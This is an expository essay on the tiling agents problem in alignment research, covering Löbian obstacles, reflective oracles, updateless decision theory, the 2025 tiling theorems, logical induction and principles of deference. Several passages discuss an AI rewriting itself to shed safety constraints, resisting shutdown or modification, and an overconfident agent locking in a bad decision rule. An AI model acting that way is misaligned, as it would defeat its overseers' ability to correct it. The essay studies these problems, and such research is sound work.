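*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post that appeared by mid-2017, gives a simpler construction. A program *X* has to decide whether to accept another program *Y* as its successor. *X* loses if it makes a fatal mistake or hands over to a program that later loses. *X* accepts *Y* only if PA proves that *Y* can't lose in fewer steps than *X*.

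*X* can accept an exact copy of itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. It can also accept any program that PA proves will never lose. Accepting successors this way is safe if PA is sound and *X* makes no immediate mistake. *X* then can't lose in one step, so neither can *Y*. *X* could lose in two steps only by handing over to a program that loses in one, so it can't lose in two steps, and neither can *Y*. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

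This works because *X* compares its successor with itself and never has to show that the successor's proofs are true. People who already trust PA supply the rest of the argument. But like Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories, the approach covers only goals that fail at a definite moment, so it doesn't help with the button.

A reader of Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed an even simpler approach, in which the parent checks only that its child has the same restrictions and will pass them on. The reader conceded that successive agents built this way could never improve their basic logic, and asked whether that limitation was too severe.

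Progress also depended on how ambitious the agent was. A satisficer accepts any plan that clears a fixed threshold. A "meliorizer", as in Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 model, accepts any plan that improves on a fallback. A maximiser looks for the best available plan. The discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* places satisficers first among the agents that can provably build others like themselves, with meliorizers next. Maximisers are harder because proving that a plan is the best means comparing it with every alternative, including what other successors might have done. Soares and Fallenstein described the results up to 2014 as partial solutions. In 2018, MIRI wrote that the results on trusting an unpredictable later self still covered only limited decision procedures such as satisficing.

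### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Christiano's approach came out of MIRI's November 2012 workshop, and Yudkowsky presented it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* the following year. An agent assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. The agent should know its own probabilities, but it can't know all of them exactly. Take a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "P(*G*) is less than 0.5", and suppose the agent is certain whether P(*G*) is less than 0.5. If it is, the agent is certain of *G*, so P(*G*) should be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(*G*) is 0.5 or more, the agent is certain that *G* is false, so P(*G*) should be 0, which is also a contradiction.

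The repair allows a tiny amount of doubt. It asks only that for any rational numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The agent can now set P(*G*) to exactly 0.5. It is certain that P(*G*) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within every other interval around 0.5, however narrow. But it is not certain whether P(*G*) is below 0.5, so it can give that claim a probability of 0.5 without contradiction. A fixed-point theorem shows that some consistent assignment of probabilities has this property for all sentences at once, but it doesn't give a way to compute one.

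An agent of this kind can trust its own judgments to any finite precision, whereas no consistent theory as strong as PA can prove that everything it proves is true. But that much trust brings back the procrastination paradox.

### Oracles that reveal the successor's answer

Probability theory also lacked a good way for a Bayesian agent (one that holds probabilities over hypotheses and updates them on evidence) to form hypotheses about itself or other agents like it. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein provided one using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Will program *M* output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", even if *M* consults the same oracle. It has to answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

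The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle's rules allow either answer in that case.

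An agent with such an oracle can represent itself and its successor in a single model and calculate what to expect from handing over. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, explains why this doesn't solve the original problem. The oracle lets any computation look ahead to the output of any other, including its own, so a parent can find out what its successor will do before building it. That makes trust easy, but Vingean reflection is about what to do when the parent cannot find this out. Demski adds that this kind of computation does not appear feasible in our universe, and that Christiano's self-referring probabilities are very similar in this respect.

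A theorem about such agents could therefore show that two equally powerful reasoners with complete foresight need not disagree about their goals, but not how a weaker agent should judge a stronger one.

Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, let researchers model agents more realistically, because such agents don't need to run every computation to the end. A contributor who writes as Diffractor posted two attempts to apply such methods to tiling in 2018, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" in June and "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" in August. Six years later Demski reported one limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, which he credited to a colleague named Sam. He considered this the area where the open problems were clearest and new theorems would be easiest to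 prove.

### How much of the work stopped

In *Seeking Collaborators*, published on 1 November 2024, Demski invited people to join a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. It would run from 11 January to 27 April 2025 and take ten hours a week. He wrote that he was the only past tiling researcher he knew of who was still working on it. He was unpaid for the project and asked readers to support him through Patreon.

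The dates of published work fit his account. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists sixteen posts. Six appeared between June 2013 and July 2015, the next two are Diffractor's from 2018, and there are none between August 2018 and March 2023. The list omits the 2017 post on comparing a successor with its maker, and it doesn't cover unpublished research. Demski mentions many unpublished results and ideas, some from the summer before his announcement. So the list shows a break in public work, but people may have continued to think about the problem during that time.

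Work also resumed after the break. Five of the sixteen posts date from the first five months of 2025, including two about a lecture series by Demski and one that works through a small tiling result. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues published a paper that sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. However, the attempt to solve the problem within formal proof did nearly end.

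In a comment under his announcement, Demski himself wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results could be strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought it would be better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to try to prove every action safe, then show that these properties tile under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true. He still expected Löbian reasoning to be useful for cooperation between agents, though even there he hoped to replace Löb's theorem with a related result called Payor's Lemma.

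### Whether the results could apply to trained systems

People doubted the work's relevance almost from the start. In January 2014, MIRI published a conversation in which Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended its strategy to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic (MIRI, 2014).

Steinhardt did not accept that AI researchers widely recognised reflection as an important problem. He also doubted that safety had to be built into a system from the start. He thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it. Building it in from the start would need the least technical work, but far more effort to persuade others to do it.

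Amodei asked about systems that recognise objects by statistical learning. Nobody can see exactly what happens inside such a system, but he doubted that this made an AI using one dangerous, because the AI could understand the limits of its own vision module and even build more modules like it. He asked at what level the designers had to start thinking about the system's overall goals.

Yudkowsky was largely willing to use such a module. He worried about components that chose actions, and above all about those that chose changes to the system itself. If designers try thousands of policies in simulation and keep the one that works best, they have evidence about the simulation, which may not carry over to the real world or to a much more intelligent version of the system. He trusted statistical guarantees within their stated limits. If a barrel's contents are all independent draws from one distribution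 and a thousand trials go well, he would trust the next one to have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But he did not believe that testing could give a superintelligent system even a 90 percent chance of working.

Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that a Mars rover benefits from a very restricted environment because there isn't much stuff in space. He agreed that a superintelligent system would need much more work than a rover, but thought this work could not rely entirely on formal proofs. Muehlhauser pointed out that the rover's engineers didn't rely entirely on proofs either.

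These positions are closer than they first appear. No one in the exchange claimed that a finished system would be one large proof or that good test results would settle everything. The two sides disagreed about where a theory of self-modification was needed, and later developments support part of each side's view. Muehlhauser expected the fastest route to general AI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and developers did build powerful systems by statistical learning without first working out a theory of reflection. But a trained network that chooses an agent's actions belongs with the components that worried Yudkowsky, rather than with Amodei's vision module.

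Yudkowsky also said he had never had much hope of making an arbitrary AI project's system safe by handing it results decades later. He thought the project would have to care about safety from the beginning. If somebody had already built a large system in another way, one could probably reuse some of its parts but not add a safe architecture on top. By that standard, the proof-based results were never likely to help people who train neural networks first and look for guarantees afterwards.

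Soares and Fallenstein responded to the objection that the obstacles were only artefacts of formal logic. Researchers had found many of the same obstacles in early probabilistic logics, and people do use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They also argued that theory can make a practical question clearer before anyone can build the machine. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't determine what comes next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the description showed what a practical program had to approximate.

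The comparison explains why an unrealistic model can be worth studying, but it doesn't show that the logical model of trust was a good one. Shannon's tree contained the rules of chess and a definition of winning, and practical programs kept both. A proof-based parent starts from a readable design and an exact goal, which a trained network doesn't provide. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has come before theory in many fields. Their case depended on the claim that systems whose mistakes could kill people should be an exception.

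In the comments under *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader raised the objection again with deep learning in mind. The reader suggested concentrating on systems whose learning method stays fixed while what they learn becomes very powerful, which the reader thought clearly described current deep learning. Such a system wouldn't rewrite itself completely, so a safety argument might not need to deal with the Löbian obstacle. Demski replied that when people don't know what algorithm a network has learned, they can't rule out that it contains an inner agent with its own views on self-improvement. Demski also argued that proving what the system eventually converges to wouldn't help, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.

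His reply shows that a fixed training method doesn't by itself remove the question of self-modification, but not that existing tiling theorems answer it for a system trained that way. Demski says the theory in general has "a long way to go" before it can give non-obvious advice on real problems. He also expects that researchers could solve all the problems about logical uncertainty and still learn little about when people should trust an AI system, because that work mostly concerns AI systems with completely fixed values.

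### Three explanations for the break

The mathematics was hard. The theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong meant that anyone who wanted an endless line of theories, each proving the next one sound, had to accept nonstandard numbers or change the question. But researchers knew this by early 2014, and this difficulty doesn't explain why work on probabilistic agents, which escape the Löbian obstacle, also nearly disappeared from view after 2018. When a reader asked whether mathematics or philosophy was holding the agenda back, Demski answered that several of its subgoals were concrete mathematical problems, but new kinds of tiling theorem would need new ideas and therefore philosophical skill.

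A poor fit with neural networks may well have made the work less attractive. The critics had raised this objection by 2014, and the systems that developers went on to build made it more pressing. But Demski does not give it as his reason for leaving the Löbian route, and we can only infer that it drove the others away. He says of the lack of researchers that "part of this is about timelines". People who expect powerful AI soon have less reason to work on a theory that is far from practical use. This is one participant's view of his former colleagues' motives, but it is the most direct evidence available. Short timelines would also make the other explanations, hard mathematics and unrealistic premises, matter more.

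There is less evidence about the role of money. Demski published a post called "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" in August 2024 and had no funding for his project that November. His situation shortly before the work resumed can't explain why other people had stopped years earlier, but in a field this small, one person's salary could decide whether any work took place. The March 2025 paper appeared about four months after Demski asked for collaborators. This timing is weak evidence, because some of the paper's ideas may already have been in his unpublished notes, but it suggests that at least part of the remaining mathematics had stalled because too few people were working on it, not because it was too difficult.

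## What do the newer tiling theorems prove?

In Demski and colleagues' March 2025 paper, agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility and no longer have to prove anything, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply to them. The theorems give conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to change its own later decisions. The third theorem comes closest to Vingean reflection, because the agent needn't know which actions its later self will take, though it must know how good those actions will be, which is almost as demanding. Demski and colleagues call all of these results sketches.

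Demski drafted the paper in 2024, before the AI Safety Camp project began. Two of the project's participants, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors. Because the draft predates the project, the publication date is little evidence that a shortage of people had slowed the mathematics.

### Why an agent might want to rewrite itself

An agent that maximises expected utility can still disapprove of decisions it will make later. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10.

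The two most common decision theories both recommend refusing at that point, because the agent first updates on the coin having landed heads. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence for. The Alignment Forum's entry *updateless decision theory* notes that an agent following either theory would see the value of agreeing if asked before the flip. Such an agent therefore has a reason to rewire itself beforehand so that it will pay. Threats create the same problem. A country that deters attack by promising to retaliate may find retaliation pointless once an attack has happened, and might wish it had made retaliation binding in advance.

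Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on a related theory. A UDT agent evaluates actions with its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and does what it would have wanted to commit to then, so it pays Omega the $10. An agent that already acts on its best commitments should have no need to bind itself, so UDT looked like a natural candidate for tiling. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for it.

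### Policies and their effective versions

A policy specifies what the agent does after each observation it might make. Observations include whatever the agent remembers. A policy point is one entry in the policy, an observation paired with an action.

An action is self-modifying if it forces the agent to take particular actions at other policy points. Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the paired action is pretending to solder so convincingly that no onlooker could tell the difference.

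The doubles let us separate what an agent does from how it came to do it. Suppose a robot's policy is to solder a wire tonight and turn right at a junction tomorrow, but the new wire will force it to turn left. We can replace the soldering with pretend soldering and change tomorrow's entry in the policy to "turn left". The robot's outward behavior is the same, but it no longer modifies itself. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the effective policy.

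This works only if the replacements always end in a single result. The model therefore excludes endless loops of modification and cases where the result depends on which modification happens first. In the model, every modification is certain to work, and none can inspect the current policy before deciding what to change. Demski and colleagues were not convinced this was the best setup.

### The two-button game

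Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time:

π\*(o) = the action *a* that maximises E[*u* | π\*(o) = *a*]

Here π\* is the agent's policy, *o* is the observation, *u* is utility, and E is the expected value under the prior. For each action *a*, the agent estimates how well things would go if it were an agent that responded to *o* with *a*, and it picks the best *a*.

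This can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that this is the second time, and presses again. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs throughout.

Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to pressing red on the other occasion. The expected value of pressing red is then 5*q* dollars, and that of pressing green is 10(1 − *q*) dollars, so red is better when *q* is more than two thirds. If *q* is 0.8, the agent expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. If it has the same expectation on both occasions, it presses red twice and gets $5, although pressing green twice would have earned it $10. This happens only if the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked identical, one choice would determine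 both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

In 2010 Dai corrected the problem with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E[*u* | π\* = π]

This agent compares all four combinations of presses and picks green twice.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Any tiling theorem has to assume that the world is fair in some sense, because a world could punish agents that don't modify themselves. A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk another way, but not for being a C++ program instead of a Python one. Demski and colleagues formalize this as Policy Fairness, the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

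Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. This is because every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that behaves the same way without self-modification. Policy Fairness implies that the two are equally good, so the self-modifying policy cannot be better than every alternative.

"Strictly" matters here because the agent may still be indifferent between two policies, in which case it could choose the self-modifying one. The theorem shows only that the agent has no positive reason to rewrite itself.

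Demski and colleagues did not find this result very satisfying. A single maximisation sets every entry of the policy, so the agent never has to judge at one moment what it will do at another, much like a parent that has already worked out its successor's every move. The setup is also unrealistic, because no powerful agent could calculate its response to every possible observation in advance.

### Assuming that good policies consist of good actions

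UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes each choice while uncertain about its other choices. But an agent caught in the two-button trap would have good reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule out such traps.

Theorem 2 does this by assuming Policy Coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each action in that policy must look at least as good as the agent's actual action at that point. The agent in the trap violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse than red when the agent considers a single press.

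Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one, and so took it. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that each action in that version looks at least as good to the agent as its actual one. This includes the pretend modification, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the real one.

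The proof is valid, but its premise assumes almost all of its conclusion. Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good," rather than from any feature of how it decides. They wanted a theorem in which the agent trusts its later choice because it knows how it will make that choice.

### The chain of inequalities in Theorem 3

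Theorem 3 replaces the assumptions of Theorem 2 with five others. In it, an agent at observation *o* considers a self-modifying action *m*. Under the Limited Self-Modification assumption, *m* forces exactly one action, *f*, at one other observation, *o*′. The forced action cannot itself be self-modifying, so one modification cannot set off another.

V(*x*) is the agent's expected utility if it does *x* now, and V(*x*, *y*) is its expected utility if it does *x* now and *y* at *o*′. The harmless double of *m* is *d*. In the lines below, "the best" means the highest value that any action *x* without self-modification can give.

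1. V(*m*) = V(*d*, *f*). This is Fine-Grained Fairness. Forcing *f* is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then doing *f* anyway.
2. V(*d*, *f*) ≤ the best V(*x*, *f*), because *d* is one of the available values of *x*.
3. The best V(*x*, *f*) ≤ the best V(*x*, *y*) over all pairs, because *f* is one of the available values of *y*.
4. The best V(*x*, *y*) over all pairs ≤ the best V(*x*, *J*), where *J* means "whichever action at *o*′ belongs to the best pair". This is Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the maximum).
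5. The best V(*x*, *J*) = the best V(*x*, *K*), where *K* means "whichever action looks best at *o*′ when considered alone". This is Action Coordination, which requires the agent to be certain that *J* and *K* are the same action.
6. The best V(*x*, *K*) = the best V(*x*). This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at *o*′, so being told that it will do *K* adds nothing.

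The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary one.

Before line 4 of the proof, the agent compares particular actions such as "turn left". From line 4 on, it reasons about *J* and *K*, which are descriptions of actions, without needing to know which actions fit them. This formalizes the programmers' trust in Deep Blue. The proof-based agents lacked a step from "it followed the rule" to "the result is good", and Faith in Joint Argmax supplies that step as an assumption about the agent's expectations.

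The chain can break in the two-button game. Suppose that at the first press the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green the second time, which is worth $10. The best pair is green and green, so *J* is green. But if the agent is 80 percent sure that it will press red the second time, it is not certain that *J* and *K* are the same, and its best ordinary action is worth only $4. Line 5 then fails, and the agent strictly prefers to rewire itself, which would be the right choice. The agent can satisfy all the assumptions in this game only if it is certain that its second press will be green.

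An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, uses a cruder coordination assumption. It requires that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another. No agent could satisfy this in the two-button game, because the best response to each color is the same color. The version in the main text at least covers an agent that is sure it will coordinate with itself.

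### How much the agent has to know about itself

Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to expect at least as much from "whatever I will choose" as from the best particular choice it could name now. This is more than knowing that a maximisation picks the best option. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that the condition almost violates the Vingean requirement.

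A chess program with imperfect ratings shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose it gives a bishop move that it could play tomorrow a 60 percent chance of winning, higher than any other move. It also correctly estimates that its top-rated moves win only 55 percent of the time, because the move with the highest rating is often one it has overrated, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The program therefore calculates a 60 percent chance of winning with the bishop move but only 55 percent with whichever move its ratings put on top, so it locks in the bishop move today instead of leaving the choice to its later self.

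The assumption fails in only one direction, so an agent that overestimates the quality of its later choices satisfies it easily. Every expectation in the theorem is calculated from the agent's own prior, so the theorem shows when the agent will be content with its later self, not whether that contentment is justified. This matters for safety because an overconfident system could satisfy the conditions and leave a bad decision rule in place.

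Demski and colleagues list two further weaknesses:

- The proof places expectations inside other expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's self-referring probabilities could make this consistent, but no real machine could compute them.
- Limiting each modification to one policy point is a severe restriction. Demski and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed considerably, but not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have observed all the consequences.

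The theorem also compares every action using the same prior and utility function, so the later self has the same goal and starting beliefs as the earlier one. The later self may do new work to reach a decision, but the model has no measure of how much more capable that self is.

### Agents that cannot finish their calculations

Demski and colleagues attribute the problems with self-knowledge to the lack of a realistic treatment of computational uncertainty, which is an agent's uncertainty about the results of calculations it has not done. They start from logical induction and sketch what a version of UDT would need in that setting.

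One problem is that UDT relies on the prior. An ordinary Bayesian agent's prior may be a reasonable summary of what it believed before looking at the world, but the prior of an agent that has barely started thinking can be almost arbitrary. It would be absurd for that agent to defer to its prior forever.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows when a UDT agent should use what it has learned. Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and first lets the agent watch some practice flips. In one version, after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after those same practice flips. The agent should then use the flips to estimate the probability of heads, *h*, and pay if 100(1 − *h*) > 10*h*, or *h* < 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice flips it might have seen. The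 agent should then ignore the flips it saw and pay as though the coin were fair.

UDT uses evidence when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, and to act on them unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

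They propose treating the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence that lists all those probabilities is longer than any of the sentences they are assigned to. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat found a way to give such oversized sentences probabilities, so that each change of belief counts as learning the new list. His conditions still permit an odd solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's beliefs will be the same as today's, even though they keep changing. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a better tiling theorem, which they expect to be "still woefully unrealistic". An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for this setting, but no tiling theorem.

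### Two attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changed how the model treats self-modification. The earlier paper put self-modifying actions in a separate class and assumed their effects were certain. In the new one, the agent may assign any action some probability of disrupting its own computation. For example, a robot that carries a bucket of water past its own computer takes a small risk of this kind without intending to modify itself.

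The change removes the distinction between actions directed at the world and actions directed at the agent itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already refused to rely on this distinction in 2013. The change also drops the assumption that modifications always work. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a web document from 2026, tries to weaken the assumption about knowing the value of an unforeseen choice. Nobody appears to have reviewed it. It has no byline, but it is on the personal site of Ed, who gives no surname and describes himself as a mathematics doctoral student who researches alignment and quantitative finance.

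The document's simplest claim follows from the chain. If the agent's faith in its later choice falls short by at most ε, line 4 holds once we add ε to its right-hand side. The later steps don't increase the error, so the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. For the chess program above, ε is 0.05, so locking in the bishop move can look at most 0.05 better than leaving the decision open.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* makes the more ambitious claim that learning closes the gap on average. In its setup, an agent faces the same kind of decision over many rounds and learns how good its options are. The paper claims that the average strength of the agent's preference for self-modification then falls to zero, even though the agent makes errors about both the values of its options and its own decision procedure.

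An average of zero still permits mistakes. If the agent wrongly prefers self-modification in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it has done so 100 times by round 10,000, or in 1 percent of rounds. That share keeps falling toward zero, but the mistakes never stop. If a modification is permanent, a single mistake could remove a safety property for good. Even if the proof is correct, the guarantee is therefore much weaker than Theorem 3's, which applies to every decision.

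The learning result needs other assumptions. One version requires that the agent's action at one observation carry no information about its action at another, and that the same action be best whatever happens elsewhere. A weaker substitute requires only that the action the agent actually takes be the best response to everything it might do at the other observation. This excludes the two-button game, and the agent may settle for a policy that is not the best overall.

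A third version avoids these conditions by having the agent keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often, so that it learns what each is worth. It never has to try a real self-modification, because the pretend version followed by the forced action has the same value. In the two-button game, this would let it discover that pressing green twice pays $10. But the method needs many rounds, as the document acknowledges, and trying every combination is unacceptable if one of them could be fatal. All versions still require that a modification change only one policy point. The document leaves open what happens when the successor has a separate system of beliefs, and suggests that the communication mechanism in Demski's 2025 paper might help.

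### Who trusts whom

Demski and colleagues name four pairings of a trustor, the agent that decides whether to modify, and a trustee, the agent whose decisions are at stake:

| Trustor and trustee | What a tiling theorem would address |
|---|---|
| AI to AI | Whether a system keeps its safety properties as it changes |
| Agent to agent | Whether a decision theory recommends replacing itself, as causal decision theory does in some problems |
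| Human to AI | Whether people would have cause to wish that a system built to a given design were different |
| AI to human | Whether a system lets people modify it or shut it down without preventing, encouraging or manipulating them |

Theorems 1 to 3 fit the first two rows best, because an agent and its later self can share a prior and a utility function. Such results can matter even for a system that cannot rewrite itself. Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance.

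People and AI systems don't share a prior, and people can't write down their utility function. Demski hopes to address the first problem with "open-minded" updatelessness, in which an agent acts on commitments that fit a prior it doesn't yet know. He would combine this with assistance games, which so far assume that people already know their own values. He suspects the combination would solve the corrigibility problem.

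An agent that serves several people must meet further requirements. Andrew Critch's work on such agents shows only that the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be disastrous for one person, and Demski wants to rule that out. Critch also assumes that everyone describes the world in the same terms. Demski has ideas about how to drop that assumption, but calls them murky and speculative.

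These extensions remain plans. Abram Demski has since made refining decision theory a lower priority in order to study when a reasoner that represents human progress should trust one that represents AI progress, according to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme.

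## When should one reasoner defer to another that knows more?

To defer to another reasoner is to replace one's own estimate or choice with theirs, and their greater knowledge alone does not justify doing so. The 2025 tiling theorems concern an agent and its later self, which share a goal and a set of starting beliefs. Someone who takes advice from an expert or an AI system can't assume that they share either with the adviser.

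Suppose each act available to us is worth either +10 or −10, doing nothing is worth 0, and two advisers each recommend some of the acts. If 80 percent of the acts the first adviser recommends are good, following it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or +6 on average. If only 40 percent of the acts the second recommends are good, following it is worth −2 on average, and we would do better to ignore it. The second adviser may still know more than the first. It may even know exactly which acts are good, but recommend some bad ones because it earns a commission on them.

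We can learn from the second adviser without obeying it. If half of all acts are good and it recommends half of all acts, then 60 percent of the acts it advises against must be good, and doing an act it advises against is worth +2 on average.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

The simplest adviser to analyse is the reasoner itself after more thought. Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin toss that nobody has seen, but badly for the 87,653rd digit of π, which anyone could find by calculation alone. The theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

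*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50 percent on some day, it will buy or sell that share for 50 cents that day. Programs trade these shares while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard by simulating the traders and setting each day's prices so that they have almost nothing to gain.

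This pressure makes prices reflect patterns long before proofs are found. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, shares in "this digit is a 7" settle near 10 cents, because a trader could profit repeatedly from any other price.

It also connects today's prices to later ones. If traders could regularly spot 60-cent shares that would cost 90 cents a month later, they would buy them now and sell them then until the gap closed. The paper's self-trust theorem is a more precise result of this kind. Roughly, it states that

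P<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as the reasoner keeps thinking". Suppose a logical inductor currently gives φ a low probability. Conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95 percent, its current probability for φ is still at least about 95 percent.

The proof-based agents could not go from "my successor will prove this" to "this is true". A logical inductor can make a similar step because it needs only a high probability. It also comes to trust its own axioms to a limited extent. If it reasons from Peano arithmetic, it learns to expect no contradiction from proofs up to any length we can compute, but it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general.

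The exact theorem has to be slightly weaker than the formula. Consider the sentence "On day 100, I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the probability on that day is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner should assign it probability 0 instead of 0.5. The theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at *p* with a gradual one, which lets the reasoner trust its later beliefs in general but still expect to outperform them on paradoxes like this.

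All of this concerns the reasoner's future beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not make decisions. An agent can trust its later self's beliefs without trusting its decisions. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent can fully trust, before the flip, its later belief that the coin landed heads, yet still want to stop its later self from refusing to pay. A later self could also have accurate beliefs but a different goal.

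Estimating the value of acts the agent never takes is another problem. In formal logic, "if the agent presses the button, it wins" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't press. A share in that sentence then pays $1 regardless of what pressing would have done, so traders lose nothing by overrating the result of pressing. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the paper gives no good bounds on how long that takes.

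### Using someone else's probabilities

Philosophers who study deference have considered an obvious rule called Reflection, which is to adopt an expert's probability when you learn it. Dorst, in *Evidence*, explains why this fails for experts who are unsure that they are the expert. Suppose that either you or Imani is the expert. Imani is certain that she is, while you think the odds are even. You then learn that the expert assigns a 50 percent probability to Imani being the expert. Under Reflection, you would adopt that figure. But Imani is certain, so the 50 percent must be your own probability. That means you are the expert, and the probability that Imani is the expert is zero.

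Dorst's alternative uses thresholds instead of exact values. Let A(*q*) be the adviser's probability for a statement *q*, and Pr your own. The simple form of his Trust principle is

Pr(*q* | A(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

If you learn that the adviser is at least 70 percent confident in a claim, you should be at least 70 percent confident in it too. The full principle requires the same after you and the adviser both take some further fact into account. Dorst developed the principle to describe how people should treat their own evidence when they aren't sure what it supports. The simple form closely resembles the self-trust theorem, with the later self as the adviser.

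Dorst conjectured that anyone who satisfied Trust would also be willing to let the adviser make any decision for them. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. In it, you think the world is in one of three states, with probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so you would decline it because you expect to lose 0.26. The adviser has different probabilities in each state, and a computer check confirms that you satisfy Trust towards it. But the adviser values the bet at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, so it would always accept, and you would not want it to decide for you.

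They repaired the principle by applying it to any quantity, not just to whether a statement is true. Let A(*X*) be the adviser's estimate of a quantity *X*, and E your own expectation. Total Trust requires that, for every *X* and every threshold *t*,

E[*X* | A(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

The bet violates this condition. The adviser's estimate is always at least 0.3, so learning that it is at least 0.3 doesn't change your own estimate of −0.26.

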